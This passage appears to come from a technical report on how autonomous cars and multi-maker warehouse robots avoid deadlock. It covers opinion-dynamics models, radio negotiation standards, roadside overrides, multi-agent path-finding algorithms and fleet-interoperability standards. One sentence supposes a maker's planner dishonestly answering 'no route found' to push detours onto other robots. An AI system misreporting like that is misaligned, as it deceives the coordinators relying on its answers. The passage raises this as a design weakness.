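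Each car keeps a running number, which the researchers call its opinion. If the number is positive when the car has to act, it goes first, and if it is negative, it gives way. Call the numbers z₁ and z₂. In the simplest version they change as follows:

dz₁/dt = −d·z₁ + r·tanh(k(z₁ − z₂))

dz₂/dt = −d·z₂ + r·tanh(k(z₂ − z₁))

The first term on the right pulls each number back towards zero. The second pushes it away from the other car's number, and tanh limits the push to r. The constants d, r and k are positive.

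Adding the two equations cancels the pushes, so the sum of the numbers shrinks to zero and the cars end up with opposite values. Subtracting them gives an equation for the gap g = z₁ − z₂:

dg/dt = −d·g + 2r·tanh(k·g)

While the gap is small, tanh(k·g) is almost equal to k·g, so the gap grows at the rate 2rk − d. If r is greater than d/(2k), this rate is positive and any small difference between the cars grows. In the paper's main example all three constants are 3, so the gap grows tenfold about every 0.15 units of time. Two identical cars would remain tied only if their numbers were exactly equal, which sensor noise makes very unlikely. If the other car keeps driving forward regardless, its number stays positive and pushes the first car's number below zero.

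The cars can do this without radio. Each one estimates the other's number by comparing how the other car moves with how it would move if it were going first or giving way.

Qi and colleagues prove that two cars will always reach an acceptable outcome if certain conditions hold. Both cars must know in advance which outcomes are acceptable and which actions go with which role. The other car must be "rational", meaning that each of its actions belongs to at least one acceptable outcome. For each role the other car might take, the first car must have a response that works with everything the other might do in that role. The constant r must exceed the threshold, and the situation must stay unchanged long enough for the numbers to settle before the cars act. Without radio, each car must also read the other's movements accurately enough.

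The first condition would still require different makers to agree, but only that either car may go first, which is easier than agreeing on which one does.

The researchers simulated two cars in a narrow passage with a place to pull in, and ran every pairing of four strategies 100 times. Two of the strategies had fixed but conflicting rules for which car should pull in. A third gave priority to whichever car was closer to the narrow part. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded.

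| Car 1 | Fixed roles A | Fixed roles B | Closer car first | Opinion-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles A | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| Fixed roles B | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Closer car first | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| Opinion-guided | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The zeros result from a clash of conventions, like the one between northbound-first and southbound-first robots. The 76 is more surprising, because both cars were following the same priority rule. They failed when they were almost equally close to the narrow part, since noise and delay could make them calculate different answers about which was closer. A tie-break rule therefore has to depend on something both cars can determine reliably, and a serial number is better for this than a distance.

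In the test that produced the perfect scores, each car knew the other's destination, which a real car would have to guess from turn signals and road position. The method also handles only two agents with two options. With three cars, as in the October standoff in Austin, the equations no longer guarantee that the cars settle into compatible roles. Qi and colleagues simulated ten cars in a maze of narrow streets, assuming that no car would meet more than one other at a time, and all ten arrived without a collision or deadlock.

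### Negotiating by radio

Cars with radios can send each other information that is hard to infer from movement, including where they are going. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts such cooperation into four classes in its standard J3216. The right-hand column of the table applies each class to two cars that meet in a narrow street.

| Class | What the cars exchange | Effect in a narrow street |
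|---|---|---|
| Status-sharing | Position, speed and what their sensors detect | Each car knows where the other is, but both may still wait |
| Intent-sharing | Planned movements | Each knows that the plans conflict, but not which car should change its plan |
| Agreement-seeking | Proposals and replies | One car asks to go first and the other accepts or refuses |
| Prescriptive | Instructions from an authorised party | A car backs up because a control centre or roadside unit has told it to |

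Only agreement-seeking and prescriptive messages assign the cars different roles. Intent-sharing could even cause a livelock if both cars saw the conflict and changed their plans.

The European standards body ETSI has studied agreement-seeking for lane changes, merges, junctions and roundabouts, and calls the whole system a Manoeuvre Coordination Service. A negotiation at the gap between parked cars could go roughly like this. A Waymo sends a request to use the gap from 10 to 18 seconds from now, and for the oncoming Zoox to wait before the first parked car. The Zoox's software checks that it can stop there safely and sends back an acceptance. The Waymo now has a reservation and drives through, and then the Zoox continues on its own route. If the Zoox refuses or doesn't reply, the Waymo has to drive as if it had no radio.

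Meanwhile, both cars continue their routine broadcasts of position and speed. According to ETSI's *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024), these broadcasts can act as an implicit acknowledgement because they show whether each car is carrying out the agreed manoeuvre.

Negotiation does not remove the symmetry problem entirely. If both cars request the gap at the same moment, and each refuses the other's request so that it can take the gap itself, the protocol needs a tie-break rule, like the one airliners use when their collision-avoidance units choose the same manoeuvre.

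ETSI's study was groundwork for a European standard. It collects message formats from French, German and European research projects with the aim of deriving a common one. ETSI's examples also include the message format from J3186, SAE's own protocol for sharing and coordinating manoeuvres. A Waymo that used one format could not coordinate manoeuvres with a Zoox that used another, so the choice of format matters about as much as the procedure.

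Simulations suggest that exchanging messages is not enough by itself to prevent collisions and deadlocks. In *COSAFE*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran seven driving systems on 46 routes in the CARLA simulator, with two to eight copies of one system on each route. CoLMDriver, whose cars negotiate using a language model, had the best overall driving score, 80 out of 100, but also had seven deadlocks and 18 collisions. TCP, which sends no messages, scored 71, with four deadlocks and 21 collisions. CoDriving, whose cars share what they see, scored 68, with four deadlocks and 40 collisions. These systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of messages.

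CoLMDriver was also slow, taking an average of 4.8 seconds for each planning step on the researchers' computers. A car at 50 km/h travels about 67 metres in that time. Such a delay is acceptable when two cars have already stopped, but too long when they are merging onto a motorway.

### Overruling cars from the roadside

Wang and colleagues built CoSafe to prevent failures in such systems without changing their code. It is a form of prescriptive cooperation run by a roadside unit, a computer with sensors and a radio beside the road. Each car sends the unit its position, its planned path and a processed overhead view of its surroundings. The unit combines this with its own observations, predicts the next three seconds, and checks for collisions, missed stop signals, deadlocks and cars that have stalled for no reason. It finds deadlocks by building a wait-for graph from stopped cars and conflicting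 paths, much as STCLocker does.

A car that passes the checks drives as usual. For each car that fails, the unit generates several possible paths, then picks a combination of paths that don't conflict. It also records which car has to yield to which, so that the roles don't flip back and forth. If no combination works, it sends a brake command to every car that failed the checks.

CoSafe cut the total number of violations across the seven systems from 492 to 60, or by 87.80 per cent. Collisions made up 371 of the original 492, and two systems, UniAD and VAD, caused 275 of those. The overall reduction therefore mostly reflects how well CoSafe prevents crashes by two systems that drive poorly. Deadlocks fell by less, from 56 to 18, and with VAD they rose from one to five. Wang and colleagues explain that when cars were already too close together, the unit could offer only braking, so some likely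 crashes became deadlocks.

A safety system that deals with one car at a time makes this trade-off much worse. The researchers also tested ARGUS, which takes over a single car when it is in danger, on the three driving systems it supports. It cut collisions from 296 to 61 but increased deadlocks from 14 to 40, because cars gave way independently and then waited for one another. With CoSafe, the same three driving systems had 20 collisions and 8 deadlocks. Makers that each add a cautious emergency stop to their own cars could therefore reduce crashes but create more jams.

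Wang and colleagues also replaced CoSafe's joint choice of paths with simpler methods, using TCP as the driving system. When the unit chose the best path for each flagged car separately, collisions rose to 82, almost four times as many as with no intervention. Random braking, which resembles the coin toss in the corridor, led to 26 collisions and eight deadlocks. A fixed order of priority led to 18 collisions and two deadlocks, while the joint choice led to two collisions and one deadlock. Coin tosses work well for two stationary robots, but evidently not for moving cars that have to avoid other traffic.

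### Mixed systems and unreliable radio

The 87.80 per cent figure comes from routes on which every car ran the same system. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues put cars running TCP, LMDrive and UniAD on the same routes, in roughly equal numbers. These mixed groups had 51 collisions and six deadlocks without CoSafe, and nine collisions and two deadlocks with it. Total violations fell by 78 per cent, from 79 to 17.

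Without CoSafe, mixing designs made little difference overall, as in the simulated traffic in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. When each of the three systems drove only among its own copies, they averaged 59 collisions and about eight deadlocks. The mixed groups had slightly fewer of both, though more cars stalled. This is some evidence that mixed traffic need not be worse than the average of single-system traffic, but six deadlocks are too few to settle the matter, and these are research systems, not the software of competing robotaxi companies.

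The mixed test was easier in one way than driving on a street would be, because all the cars used the same software to produce the overhead view they sent to the roadside unit. Competing makers would first have to agree on a format for that view.

To imitate a poor radio link, the researchers delayed or dropped the unit's messages to cars running TCP. The table counts violations over all 46 routes.

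| Condition | Collisions | Missed stop signals | Deadlocks | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No roadside unit | 21 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Messages on time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Messages 250 milliseconds late | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Messages 500 milliseconds late | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 per cent of messages lost | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

CoSafe still helped in each case, though a half-second delay removed most of its benefit for deadlocks. A car that received no instruction followed its own plan. The test disrupted only the messages from the unit to the cars, so it does not show what happens when reports to the unit are late or missing.

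CoSafe would probably not have cleared the October standoff in Austin. It cannot tell a car to reverse, which may be the only way to clear a head-on standoff between rows of parked cars. It also needs a roadside unit within range, and a busy junction is more likely to have one than a side street.

### Why cars rarely negotiate

A radio is of little use until other cars have one. If one car in ten has a compatible radio and cars meet at random, only one meeting in a hundred is between two cars that can communicate. The first buyers therefore pay for equipment they can rarely use, and makers have little reason to install it. A legal requirement would solve this, and the US road safety regulator proposed one for new cars in 2017, but withdrew the proposal in 2023.

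Robotaxi companies are in a better position, because each can equip its whole fleet at once. If Waymo, Zoox and Tesla adopted one protocol in Austin, any two of their cars could use it when they met, even if no private car took part. The companies would have to agree on the protocol, but they wouldn't have to wait for millions of drivers to buy new cars.

Changes in radio rules have made long-term investment in road communication risky. In 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission opened 45 of the 75 megahertz reserved for road communication to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses. It also decided to replace DSRC, the older kind of car radio, with a cellular kind that cannot communicate directly with it.

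*Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much data each car can send as more cars share a channel. Short text and lists of detected objects fit easily within the remaining capacity, but raw sensor data and the internal data of neural networks far exceed it. A request to use a gap for eight seconds is tiny, so bandwidth is not an obstacle to negotiation. It may be an obstacle for CoSafe, whose cars send the roadside unit the kind of neural network data that Gao and colleagues consider impractical on a large scale.

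Data from another maker's car is also hard to trust. Gao and colleagues warn that even two identical neural networks trained on slightly different data may represent the same scene in subtly different ways, and combining their outputs can then produce errors without setting off any alarm. They propose that cars instead exchange plain sentences, such as "I am slowing down for an unsteady cyclist", which software from any maker could interpret. That would avoid the mismatch between networks, but a sentence can still be wrong, and language models can be too slow for moving traffic, as CoLMDriver was at 4.8 seconds.

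Errors matter more when a car acts on them. Suppose a Zoox accepts a Waymo's request to back up, and hits a cyclist whom neither car had detected. Zoox could argue that Waymo asked for the manoeuvre, and Waymo could argue that Zoox should have checked behind its own car. If a roadside unit was involved, its operator could also be liable. A company that accepts no requests avoids such disputes, and if its cars get stuck, other road users suffer much of the delay.

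In 2026 researchers still regarded reliable communication between cars of different makes as a future development. Qi and colleagues designed their method to work without it because they consider it often impractical or unavailable. Wang and colleagues' method, CoSafe, depends on it, and they expect CoSafe to become more useful as radio links improve and carmakers adopt standard interfaces for outside instructions.

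## Planning paths for many robots at once

If one company owns every robot on a warehouse floor, a central computer can plan all their routes before they move, so the robots don't need to negotiate. Researchers call this task multi-agent path finding. Several methods come with proofs that every robot will arrive, but the proofs assume that all the robots follow the same planner, or at least the same rules, and robots from different makers usually don't.

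### The problem and how hard it is

The planner divides the floor into cells, each with room for one robot. The cells are the nodes of a graph, and edges join neighbouring cells. Every robot has a start and a goal. In each time step, a robot either moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is.

Let π_A[t] be the cell that robot A occupies at step t. A valid plan must avoid two kinds of conflict. Two robots may not occupy one cell at the same step:

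π_A[t] = π_B[t]

They also may not swap cells, because they would have to drive through each other:

π_A[t + 1] = π_B[t] and π_B[t + 1] = π_A[t]

A robot may enter a cell just as another robot leaves it, so a line of robots can start moving together. Planners usually try to minimise either the robots' total travel time or the time when the last robot arrives.

Finding the best plan is difficult because there are so many possibilities. Ten robots on a floor of 100 cells can be arranged in about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is sure to be fast on large cases. Okumura, Machida and colleagues (2019) note in *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* that it remains NP-hard even if the last robot may arrive late by any fixed fraction of the best possible time below one third.

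Finding a plan, even an inefficient one, is much easier if robots can drive both ways along every edge, because the work then grows only with the cube of the number of cells. With one-way edges, the problem is NP-complete in general, although a fast method exists for layouts that are sufficiently well connected. One-way aisles, which prevent head-on deadlocks, can therefore make planning harder.

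Real robots also have size and shape. Even deciding whether a plan exists is NP-hard for round robots moving among walls of any shape, according to Čáp, Novák and colleagues' *Prioritized Planning Algorithms for Trajectory Coordination of Multiple Mobile Robots* (2014).

### Planning one robot after another

In a simple example, a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, and a side pocket, P, that opens off cell 4. Robot A has to get from cell 1 to cell 5, and robot B from cell 5 to cell 1. Each would need four steps if it were alone in the corridor.

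Prioritised planning ranks the robots and plans them in that order. Each robot takes the fastest route that avoids the robots already planned, and ignores the others. If A plans first, it drives straight through. B then has to keep out of A's way, and can do so by waiting in the pocket:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
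| B's cell | 5 | 4 | P | P | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A takes four steps and B takes seven, for a total of 11, which is the best possible.

If B plans first, it drives straight through and leaves A with nowhere to go. A can reach the pocket only through cell 3, and B enters cell 3 at step 2, the earliest A could get there. The planner reports failure, even though a plan exists.

If the pocket is beside cell 3 instead, both planning orders fail. The solution is for one robot to set off a step late while the other pulls into the pocket, but the robot that plans first ignores the other, so it has no reason to wait. Čáp and colleagues use a similar corridor to show that prioritised planning can miss a solution whichever robot plans first.

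### Branching on each clash

Conflict-based search, or CBS, avoids this problem by not ranking the robots. The planner first finds the fastest route for each robot as if the others did not exist, then looks for a clash and tries both ways of removing it (Veerapaneni, Tang and colleagues, *Conflict-Based Search as a Protocol*, 2025).

With the pocket back beside cell 4, the independent routes take eight steps in total and put both robots in cell 3 at step 2. One of them must be kept out of that cell at that step, so the search splits into two branches, one for each robot.

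| Branch | New route | Total steps | Next clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A may not be in cell 3 at step 2 | A: 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | The robots swap cells 2 and 3 |
| B may not be in cell 3 at step 2 | B: 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 9 | The robots swap cells 3 and 4 |

Neither branch solves the problem, because waiting one step only moves the clash. The planner therefore splits each branch again, always continuing with the shortest plan found so far. In the branch that restricts B, two more bans stop B from driving from cell 4 to cell 3 at step 3 and from being in cell 4 at that step. B's fastest remaining routes take seven steps, and one of them is the route where B waits in the pocket.

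The planner checks all combinations with fewer steps first, so no plan can take fewer than 11. On a grid, CBS always finds the best plan if any plan exists and the computer has enough time and memory. But the number of branches can grow very quickly, and Okumura and colleagues write that even the best optimal planners struggle with a few hundred robots.

### Deciding one step at a time

Priority inheritance with backtracking, or PIBT, plans one step at a time. In each step, the highest-ranked robot chooses first and picks the cell closest to its goal. Any lower-ranked robot in that cell has to move, and it temporarily inherits the higher rank so that it can make others move in turn.

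Suppose A outranks B in the same corridor. In the first step, A moves to cell 2 and B to cell 4. In the second, A takes cell 3, which was also B's first choice, so B stays in cell 4. A then requests cell 4. B inherits A's rank and has to leave, but it can't move to cell 3 because the two robots would be swapping places. Its remaining options are cell 5 and the pocket, both four steps from its goal.

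If B picks the pocket, A drives past and both robots arrive, again in 11 steps. If B picks cell 5, A moves up to cell 4 and then tries to enter cell 5. B inherits A's rank again but now has nowhere to move. It reports this to A, which takes its next-best choice and stays where it is. The same thing happens in every step after that.

Waiting does not change the ranks. In *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020), a robot's priority rises with every step until it reaches its goal, and then drops. Here both priorities rise together, so A stays ahead of B forever. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance* (2022) identifies the same weakness at dead ends and proposes temporary priorities to fix it.

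The inherited rank matters only when there are three or more robots. Without it, a robot ranked between A and B could take the cell that B needs and so hold up A indirectly. *winPIBT* (2019) shows the rank passing along a line of robots, each pushing the next. The last robot then reports back up the line whether it has somewhere to go, and the robots move only if it does.

Okumura and colleagues proved that every robot eventually reaches its goal if every pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop, because a pushed robot can then always keep moving around the loop. The corridor has no loops, so the proof does not cover it, and whether the robots get through depends on which of two equally good cells B chooses. Even where the proof applies, the robots may not all be at their goals at the same time. This matters little in a warehouse, where a robot that finishes one delivery gets another.

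PIBT is fast because it looks only one step ahead. On an ordinary laptop, it planned routes for 1,000 robots on a map of about 43,000 cells within five seconds, and the plans were on average less than 1.5 times as long as optimal ones. But there is no limit to how bad a plan can be. *Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025) points out that the highest-ranked robot always takes its own best step, even if that delays all the others.

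### A layout in which planning in turn always works

A designer can improve the building's layout instead of the planner. Čáp and colleagues proved that robots planning one after another always succeed if each can drive from its start to its goal without passing through any other robot's start or goal. They call a building with this property a valid infrastructure. More exactly, if the largest robot has radius r, any two stopping places must be connected by a path that keeps the robot's centre at least r from the walls and 2r from every other stopping place.

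For the proof to work, prioritised planning must also make each robot avoid the starts of robots that have not planned yet. A robot can then wait safely at its start until all the robots ahead of it in the order have parked, and drive to its goal along a path that avoids them. In practice it can usually leave much earlier, but this slow plan always exists, so the planner always finds a solution.

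The corridor does not meet the condition, because A's goal is B's start. The revised method therefore fails whichever robot plans first, although ordinary prioritised planning succeeds if A plans first. The robots could swap ends without a pocket if each end had two parking bays, one of them empty, placed so that a parked robot blocks nobody. A would drive from its western bay to the empty eastern one, and B would then drive from its eastern bay to the empty western one.

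Čáp and colleagues compare such a building to a road network, where drivers can get from any parking space to any other without crossing a third. Many offices and factories are laid out this way, because people need to walk past a desk or machine while someone is working at it.

*Complete Decentralized Method for On-Line Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning in Valid Infrastructures* (Čáp, Vokřínek and Kleiner, 2015) extended the result to tasks that arrive at any time. The robots pass around a token, a shared record of every robot's planned route. A robot with a new task waits for the token, plans a route that avoids all the others, adds it to the record and passes the token on. Every task succeeds if the building meets the condition, no two robots have the same destination and every robot follows its route precisely. In simulations on maps of real places, robots arrived up to 48 per cent faster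 than with a popular method in which they dodge one another when they meet.

### When the robots follow different planners

Now suppose A and B belong to two companies whose planners cannot see each other's routes. Each planner sends its robot straight down the corridor, and the robots meet in cell 3. CBS starts with the same two routes but then checks them for clashes, which nobody does here. Each company could truthfully call its plan collision-free, because the plan includes only its own robots.

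A good layout still helps a little, because if both companies know where all the bays are, neither will send a robot through one, and parked robots stay out of the way. But the proof also requires each robot to know when the moving robots will have parked, and the token no longer holds that information. PIBT fails as well, because a robot cannot make another company's robot move aside unless that robot's software accepts the inherited rank.

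Companies can fall back on sensors. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) describes a planner for a robot that can see the others but does not know their goals or strategies. At each step, the robot rules out every unsafe move and takes the best remaining one. If A and B both do this in the corridor, and treat any cell that the other might enter as unsafe, they stop in cells 2 and 4 because neither will enter the empty cell between them. They avoid a collision but end up in a deadlock.

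Fleets that share their routes can still collide if one runs late. In the plan shown earlier, B moves from the pocket into cell 4 at step 4. If A is one step late, it is in cell 4 then, and they collide. B can be one step late and still enter the pocket just as A arrives, but if it is two steps late, they also collide.

A planner can guard against delays by fixing the order in which robots use each cell instead of the exact times. B then leaves the pocket only after A has cleared cell 4, and a delay to A merely makes B late. An action dependency graph records this order by showing which moves have to wait for which others. If different companies run A and B, B's software needs to find out that A has passed, and both companies have to use the same order. If A waits for B to enter the pocket while B waits for A to enter it, neither robot moves.

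The guarantees can also fail when a robot stays in its cell longer than expected. PIBT assumes that a robot told to move leaves its cell immediately. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (Tao, Yu and Hu, 2026) explains that many warehouse robots have to turn on the spot before they can drive in a new direction. When A asks for cell 4, B is facing west and the pocket is to its side, so B spends the step turning and is still in cell 4 when A expects to enter.

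The first planner that Tao and colleagues built for such robots accounted for turning, but it could still deadlock, and robots sometimes pushed others off their goals repeatedly. Their new version detects robots that are blocking each other and makes one yield. It also records pushes so it can break up repeated ones. It planned for up to 1,000 simulated robots within seconds, but a single planner controlled them all.

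Even in a building with well-placed bays, another company's robot may halt in an aisle to wait for remote help, as Waymo's cars did at junctions where the traffic lights were out. That part of the aisle then becomes a stopping place, and the layout may no longer meet the condition the bays were placed to satisfy. The halted robot also meets the hold-and-wait condition for deadlock, because it occupies the aisle while it waits.

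### Asking each maker's software for a route

Veerapaneni and colleagues propose a way to restore coordination without giving all the robots the same planner. CBS only needs each robot to supply a route that avoids certain places at certain times, and the robot's software can find that route by any method. A central coordinator can therefore run the search and send its bans to each maker's own planner. The planner returns a new route, the space the robot will occupy along it and the route's cost, or reports that it found no route.

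They tested this in simulation with five kinds of planner, from conventional route search to a neural network trained by trial and error. They created 675 problems with two to ten robots each. In 175 of them, the routes the robots planned independently did not clash. The coordinator found a collision-free plan for 54 per cent of the other 500. Robots that planned alone and followed a simple local rule succeeded in only 9 per cent. Under that rule, the lower-priority robot backed up when two robots came close, and both froze if they came closer still.

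The local rule was a weak competitor because the robots could not plan a new route once they had set off. Slow or unreliable planners may have caused many of the coordinator's failures. The coordinator had two minutes for each problem, and a single request sometimes took ten seconds. Once bans applied, the neural network found a route only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 87 to 94 per cent for the conventional search.

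CBS also loses its guarantee when robots move through real space instead of on a grid. If the coordinator bans a robot from a point at one exact instant, the robot can pause and collide there slightly later. Veerapaneni and colleagues therefore banned robots from a small square for 2.5 seconds at a time. But suppose the only workable plan has robot A cross the square at the start of that period and robot B cross two seconds later. One branch of the search bans A from the square and the other bans B, so both branches discard the plan.

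The protocol also relies on honest answers. If one maker's software replied "no route found" to every inconvenient request, the other companies' robots would have to take all the detours, and the coordinator could not distinguish this from poor planning. The experiment did not test this because one research team wrote all five planners.

A company might also object to telling a coordinator where its robots are going. In *Privacy Preserving Multi Agent Path Finding*, Lev Lehman, Stern and Shani (2026) consider fire services, police and private security firms that send vehicles to the same emergency but want to keep their routes secret. They propose adding fictitious robots. Each real robot submits several pairs of starts and goals, of which only one is genuine, and a shared planner finds routes for all of them. The robot follows its genuine route and ignores the rest. If every robot submits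 three pairs, nobody can narrow a robot's planned position at any moment to fewer than three places.

This keeps the plan free of collisions, but 20 robots need as much room as 60. The fictitious starts and goals must not overlap with any other robot's, and fixing an overlap afterwards can reveal which start-goal pairs are fictitious. A narrow corridor may have no room for fictitious robots.

### Robots that learn to avoid deadlock

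Engineers can also train robots to get past one another. Müller trained simulated warehouse robots with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA. Each robot lost a point for each collision, gained half a point for reaching its goal, and gained another point when all the robots were at their goals at the same time. A robot that parked where it blocked the others therefore missed most of the reward. The robots trained together, but afterwards each chose its own moves.

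Müller compared them with CBS and with MA-A*, another conventional search method, using four robots and 100 random sets of starts and goals on each layout. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which all four robots reached their goals.

| Layout | MA-A* | CBS | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with parallel aisles | 100 | 83 | 96 | 90 |
| The same with dead ends | 23 | 33 | 100 | 88 |
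| Warehouse with slanted aisles | 44 | 80 | 94 | 98 |
| Production hall | 34 | 77 | 97 | 93 |

The learned robots did best where space was tight, and their lead was largest in the warehouse with dead ends. Müller concludes that learning outperforms rule-based methods in complex, congested environments. But the comparison probably overstates the advantage of learning. CBS always finds a plan given enough time, so it presumably failed because of the one-minute limit, and a version that often runs out of time with four robots is far from the state of the art. The comparison also left out PIBT, which is much faster.

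When CBS succeeded, its plans were shorter than PPO's. In the warehouse with parallel aisles, the median was 18 steps for CBS and 22.5 for PPO.

The learned skills did not transfer well to other buildings. PPO robots that had trained only in the production hall succeeded in 34.3 per cent of attempts across the four layouts. Adding the warehouse with slanted aisles, without increasing the total amount of training, raised this to 57.9 per cent. Adding several small layouts designed to provoke deadlocks, instead of the warehouse, lowered it to 9.7 per cent, so practice at deadlocks apparently could not replace variety in training. Müller ran each kind of training only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

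All the robots in a group shared the same learned behaviour, so the results do not show how they would cope with another maker's robots. The cooking-game agents that did badly with unfamiliar partners had also trained only with copies of themselves.

### More robots, fewer deliveries

Adding robots to a floor increases the number of deliveries at first, but eventually reduces it. A one-way loop of 20 cells shows why, and why a shared plan matters. If all the robots follow one plan, each can move into the next cell just as the robot ahead leaves it, so they can all move in every step. A robot that can't rely on the one ahead to move has to wait until the next cell is empty. Only one robot can enter each empty cell per step, so with n robots on the loop, at most 20 − n can move.

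| Robots on the loop | Moves per step, shared plan | Most moves per step, waiting for empty cells |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 18 | 18 | 2 |

Without a shared plan, increasing the number of robots from ten to 15 halves the traffic. If the 15 robots belong to two companies that each plan only for their own fleet, the traffic depends on how the robots are ordered around the loop. All 15 can keep moving if each fleet travels as one block with a gap in front of it. If the two companies' robots alternate, nearly every robot is behind one from the other company, and only about five can move.

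Müller found a similar decline in larger groups, but measured successful attempts instead of deliveries. In the warehouse with parallel aisles, PPO robots trained in groups of four still did well in groups of eight, but never succeeded in groups of more than 17. CBS failed completely with more than 13 robots and MA-A* with more than eight. These tests are stricter than warehouse work, because an attempt fails if a single robot doesn't reach its goal, even if the others have made their deliveries. Veerapaneni and colleagues' coordinator also succeeded less often as more of the robots' original routes clashed.

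An operator can avoid the worst of this by limiting the number of robots. *Distributed Collision-free Protocol for AGVs in Industrial Environments* (Marino, Fagiolini and Pallottino, 2011) calculates such a limit for vehicles that follow the same traffic rules without a central planner. Each vehicle broadcasts its route and priority to those nearby. Before it enters a shared corridor or doorway, it has to claim the whole stretch. The claim goes to the vehicle that has waited longest or, if none has been waiting, to the one with the highest priority. Identification numbers break ties between equal priorities. A vehicle keeps its claim until it leaves, so a late vehicle delays the others but does not collide with them.

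These rules prevent deadlock only if the number of vehicles stays below the limit. A company that has the floor to itself can stop adding vehicles before it reaches the limit. If several companies share the floor, the total can be too high even if each fleet is small, so somebody has to count all the vehicles and decide how many each company may run. A coordinator above the fleets could do this, and warehouses already have interfaces and software for connecting one, such as VDA 5050 and Open-RMF.

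## Warehouses that run robots from several makers

A warehouse may need driverless forklifts for pallets, small carts for boxes and a machine that cleans the floor. No single company offers a robot that can do everything, according to *The State of Open-RMF* (2024), a talk at ROSCon, a conference for robot developers. Lia, Dydek and Theobald (2022) point out in *Why interoperability is critical to the warehouse of the future* that even a single workflow often needs robots from different makers.

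Each maker usually supplies its own fleet manager, the program that assigns its robots jobs and routes. A fleet manager has no access to the plans of another maker's robots, so it treats them as moving obstacles. Rathi's 2023 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *A novel deadlock control algorithm for a heterogeneous fleet*, explains that when two robots from different makers meet on the same path, neither can resolve the deadlock. Some sites therefore have to give each fleet its own part of the floor.

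The alternatives differ mainly in how much control a maker gives up, from having its robots only report where they are to letting another company's program decide where they go.

### Reporting position and status

In 2020 MassRobotics, a non-profit robotics centre in Boston, set up a working group of robot makers and their customers to write a shared standard. Robotics 24/7's *MassRobotics Publishes Interoperability Standard for Autonomous Mobile Robots* lists Vecna Robotics, Locus Robotics and Seegrid among its members. The group released version 1.0 in May 2021, and compliance is voluntary. According to MassRobotics, robots that follow the standard report their location, speed, direction, health and availability, and their makers keep full control of them.

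Such reports make a jam easier to find. If robots A and B from different makers meet in a corridor, one screen can show that they are facing each other, and their destinations show that each is blocking the other. Someone can then draw the wait-for graph, which neither company could do alone. But the standard doesn't let anyone make either robot back up.

A fleet manager can also use the reports to plan around the other fleet. This works well if only one manager does it, but if both do, their robots may take the same detour and meet there.

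Choi reports that the first public demonstration of the standard took place at a logistics conference in Memphis in 2021. A demonstration can show that robots from different makers interpret one another's messages correctly, but it shows little about how often they would jam on a busy floor.

### Locking a zone

An interlock reserves a whole zone for one robot or one fleet at a time, like the signal on a single-track railway. Each maker only has to let an outside system hold its robots at the edge of the zone.

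Locking a corridor makes robots wait. Suppose a corridor takes 20 seconds to drive through and five robots from one fleet arrive together. If the lock admits one robot at a time, all five take 100 seconds to get through. If it admits the whole fleet and the robots follow each other five seconds apart, they take 40 seconds, but a robot from the other fleet may have to wait for all five.

Open-RMF, free software for coordinating robots from different makers, has interlocks called mutex groups. Its developers added them for manoeuvres such as picking up a cart, which can need more room than the software's normal traffic rules provide. The German standard VDA 5050 has "release zones", which a robot may enter only with permission, as detailed in VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026).

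Interlocks can themselves cause deadlocks if two robots each hold a zone that the other needs. VDA 5050 prevents this where zones overlap by requiring a robot to get permission for all of them before it enters any. The rule does not cover adjacent zones that don't overlap, so the layout designer has to merge them or make robots claim them in a fixed order.

A robot that breaks down inside a zone keeps other robots out. Under VDA 5050, a robot's permission to be in a zone can expire, and the site chooses in advance whether a robot still inside should stop, carry on or leave. If it stops, the zone remains blocked, so the system cannot assume that a zone is empty when the permission expires.

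### Negotiating over a shared schedule

Under Open-RMF, makers keep their own fleet managers but share their robots' plans. The project began in 2018 with funding from Singapore's Ministry of Health, which wanted robots from several makers to work in hospitals without deadlocking. According to the *Next Generation Open-RMF Roadmap*, operators have since piloted or deployed it in airports, malls, hotels and libraries too. The roadmap gives no figures for jams or delays at any of these sites.

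A program called a fleet adapter connects each fleet to a shared schedule, which lists where every robot is due to be and when. The schedule gives each robot two circles, a small one for its body and a larger one for the space that other robots should leave free. A conflict occurs when one robot's small circle is due to enter another's large one.

Suppose robot A plans to enter a narrow corridor from the west at second 0, and robot B, from another maker, plans to enter from the east at second 5. Each needs 20 seconds to get through. Their destinations are in rooms off the corridor. The schedule detects the conflict and notifies both fleets.

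Each fleet first proposes the route it would prefer if the other robot did not matter. It then proposes the best route that fits around the other's preferred one. Every proposal includes a list of the robots it accommodates, as ROS's *NegotiationProposal*, the definition of the message, explains. An empty list marks a robot's preferred route. The result is two workable combinations:

| Combination | A in the corridor | B in the corridor | Total delay |
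|---|---|---|---|
| B fits around A | 0–20 s | 20–40 s | 15 s |
| A fits around B | 25–45 s | 5–25 s | 25 s |

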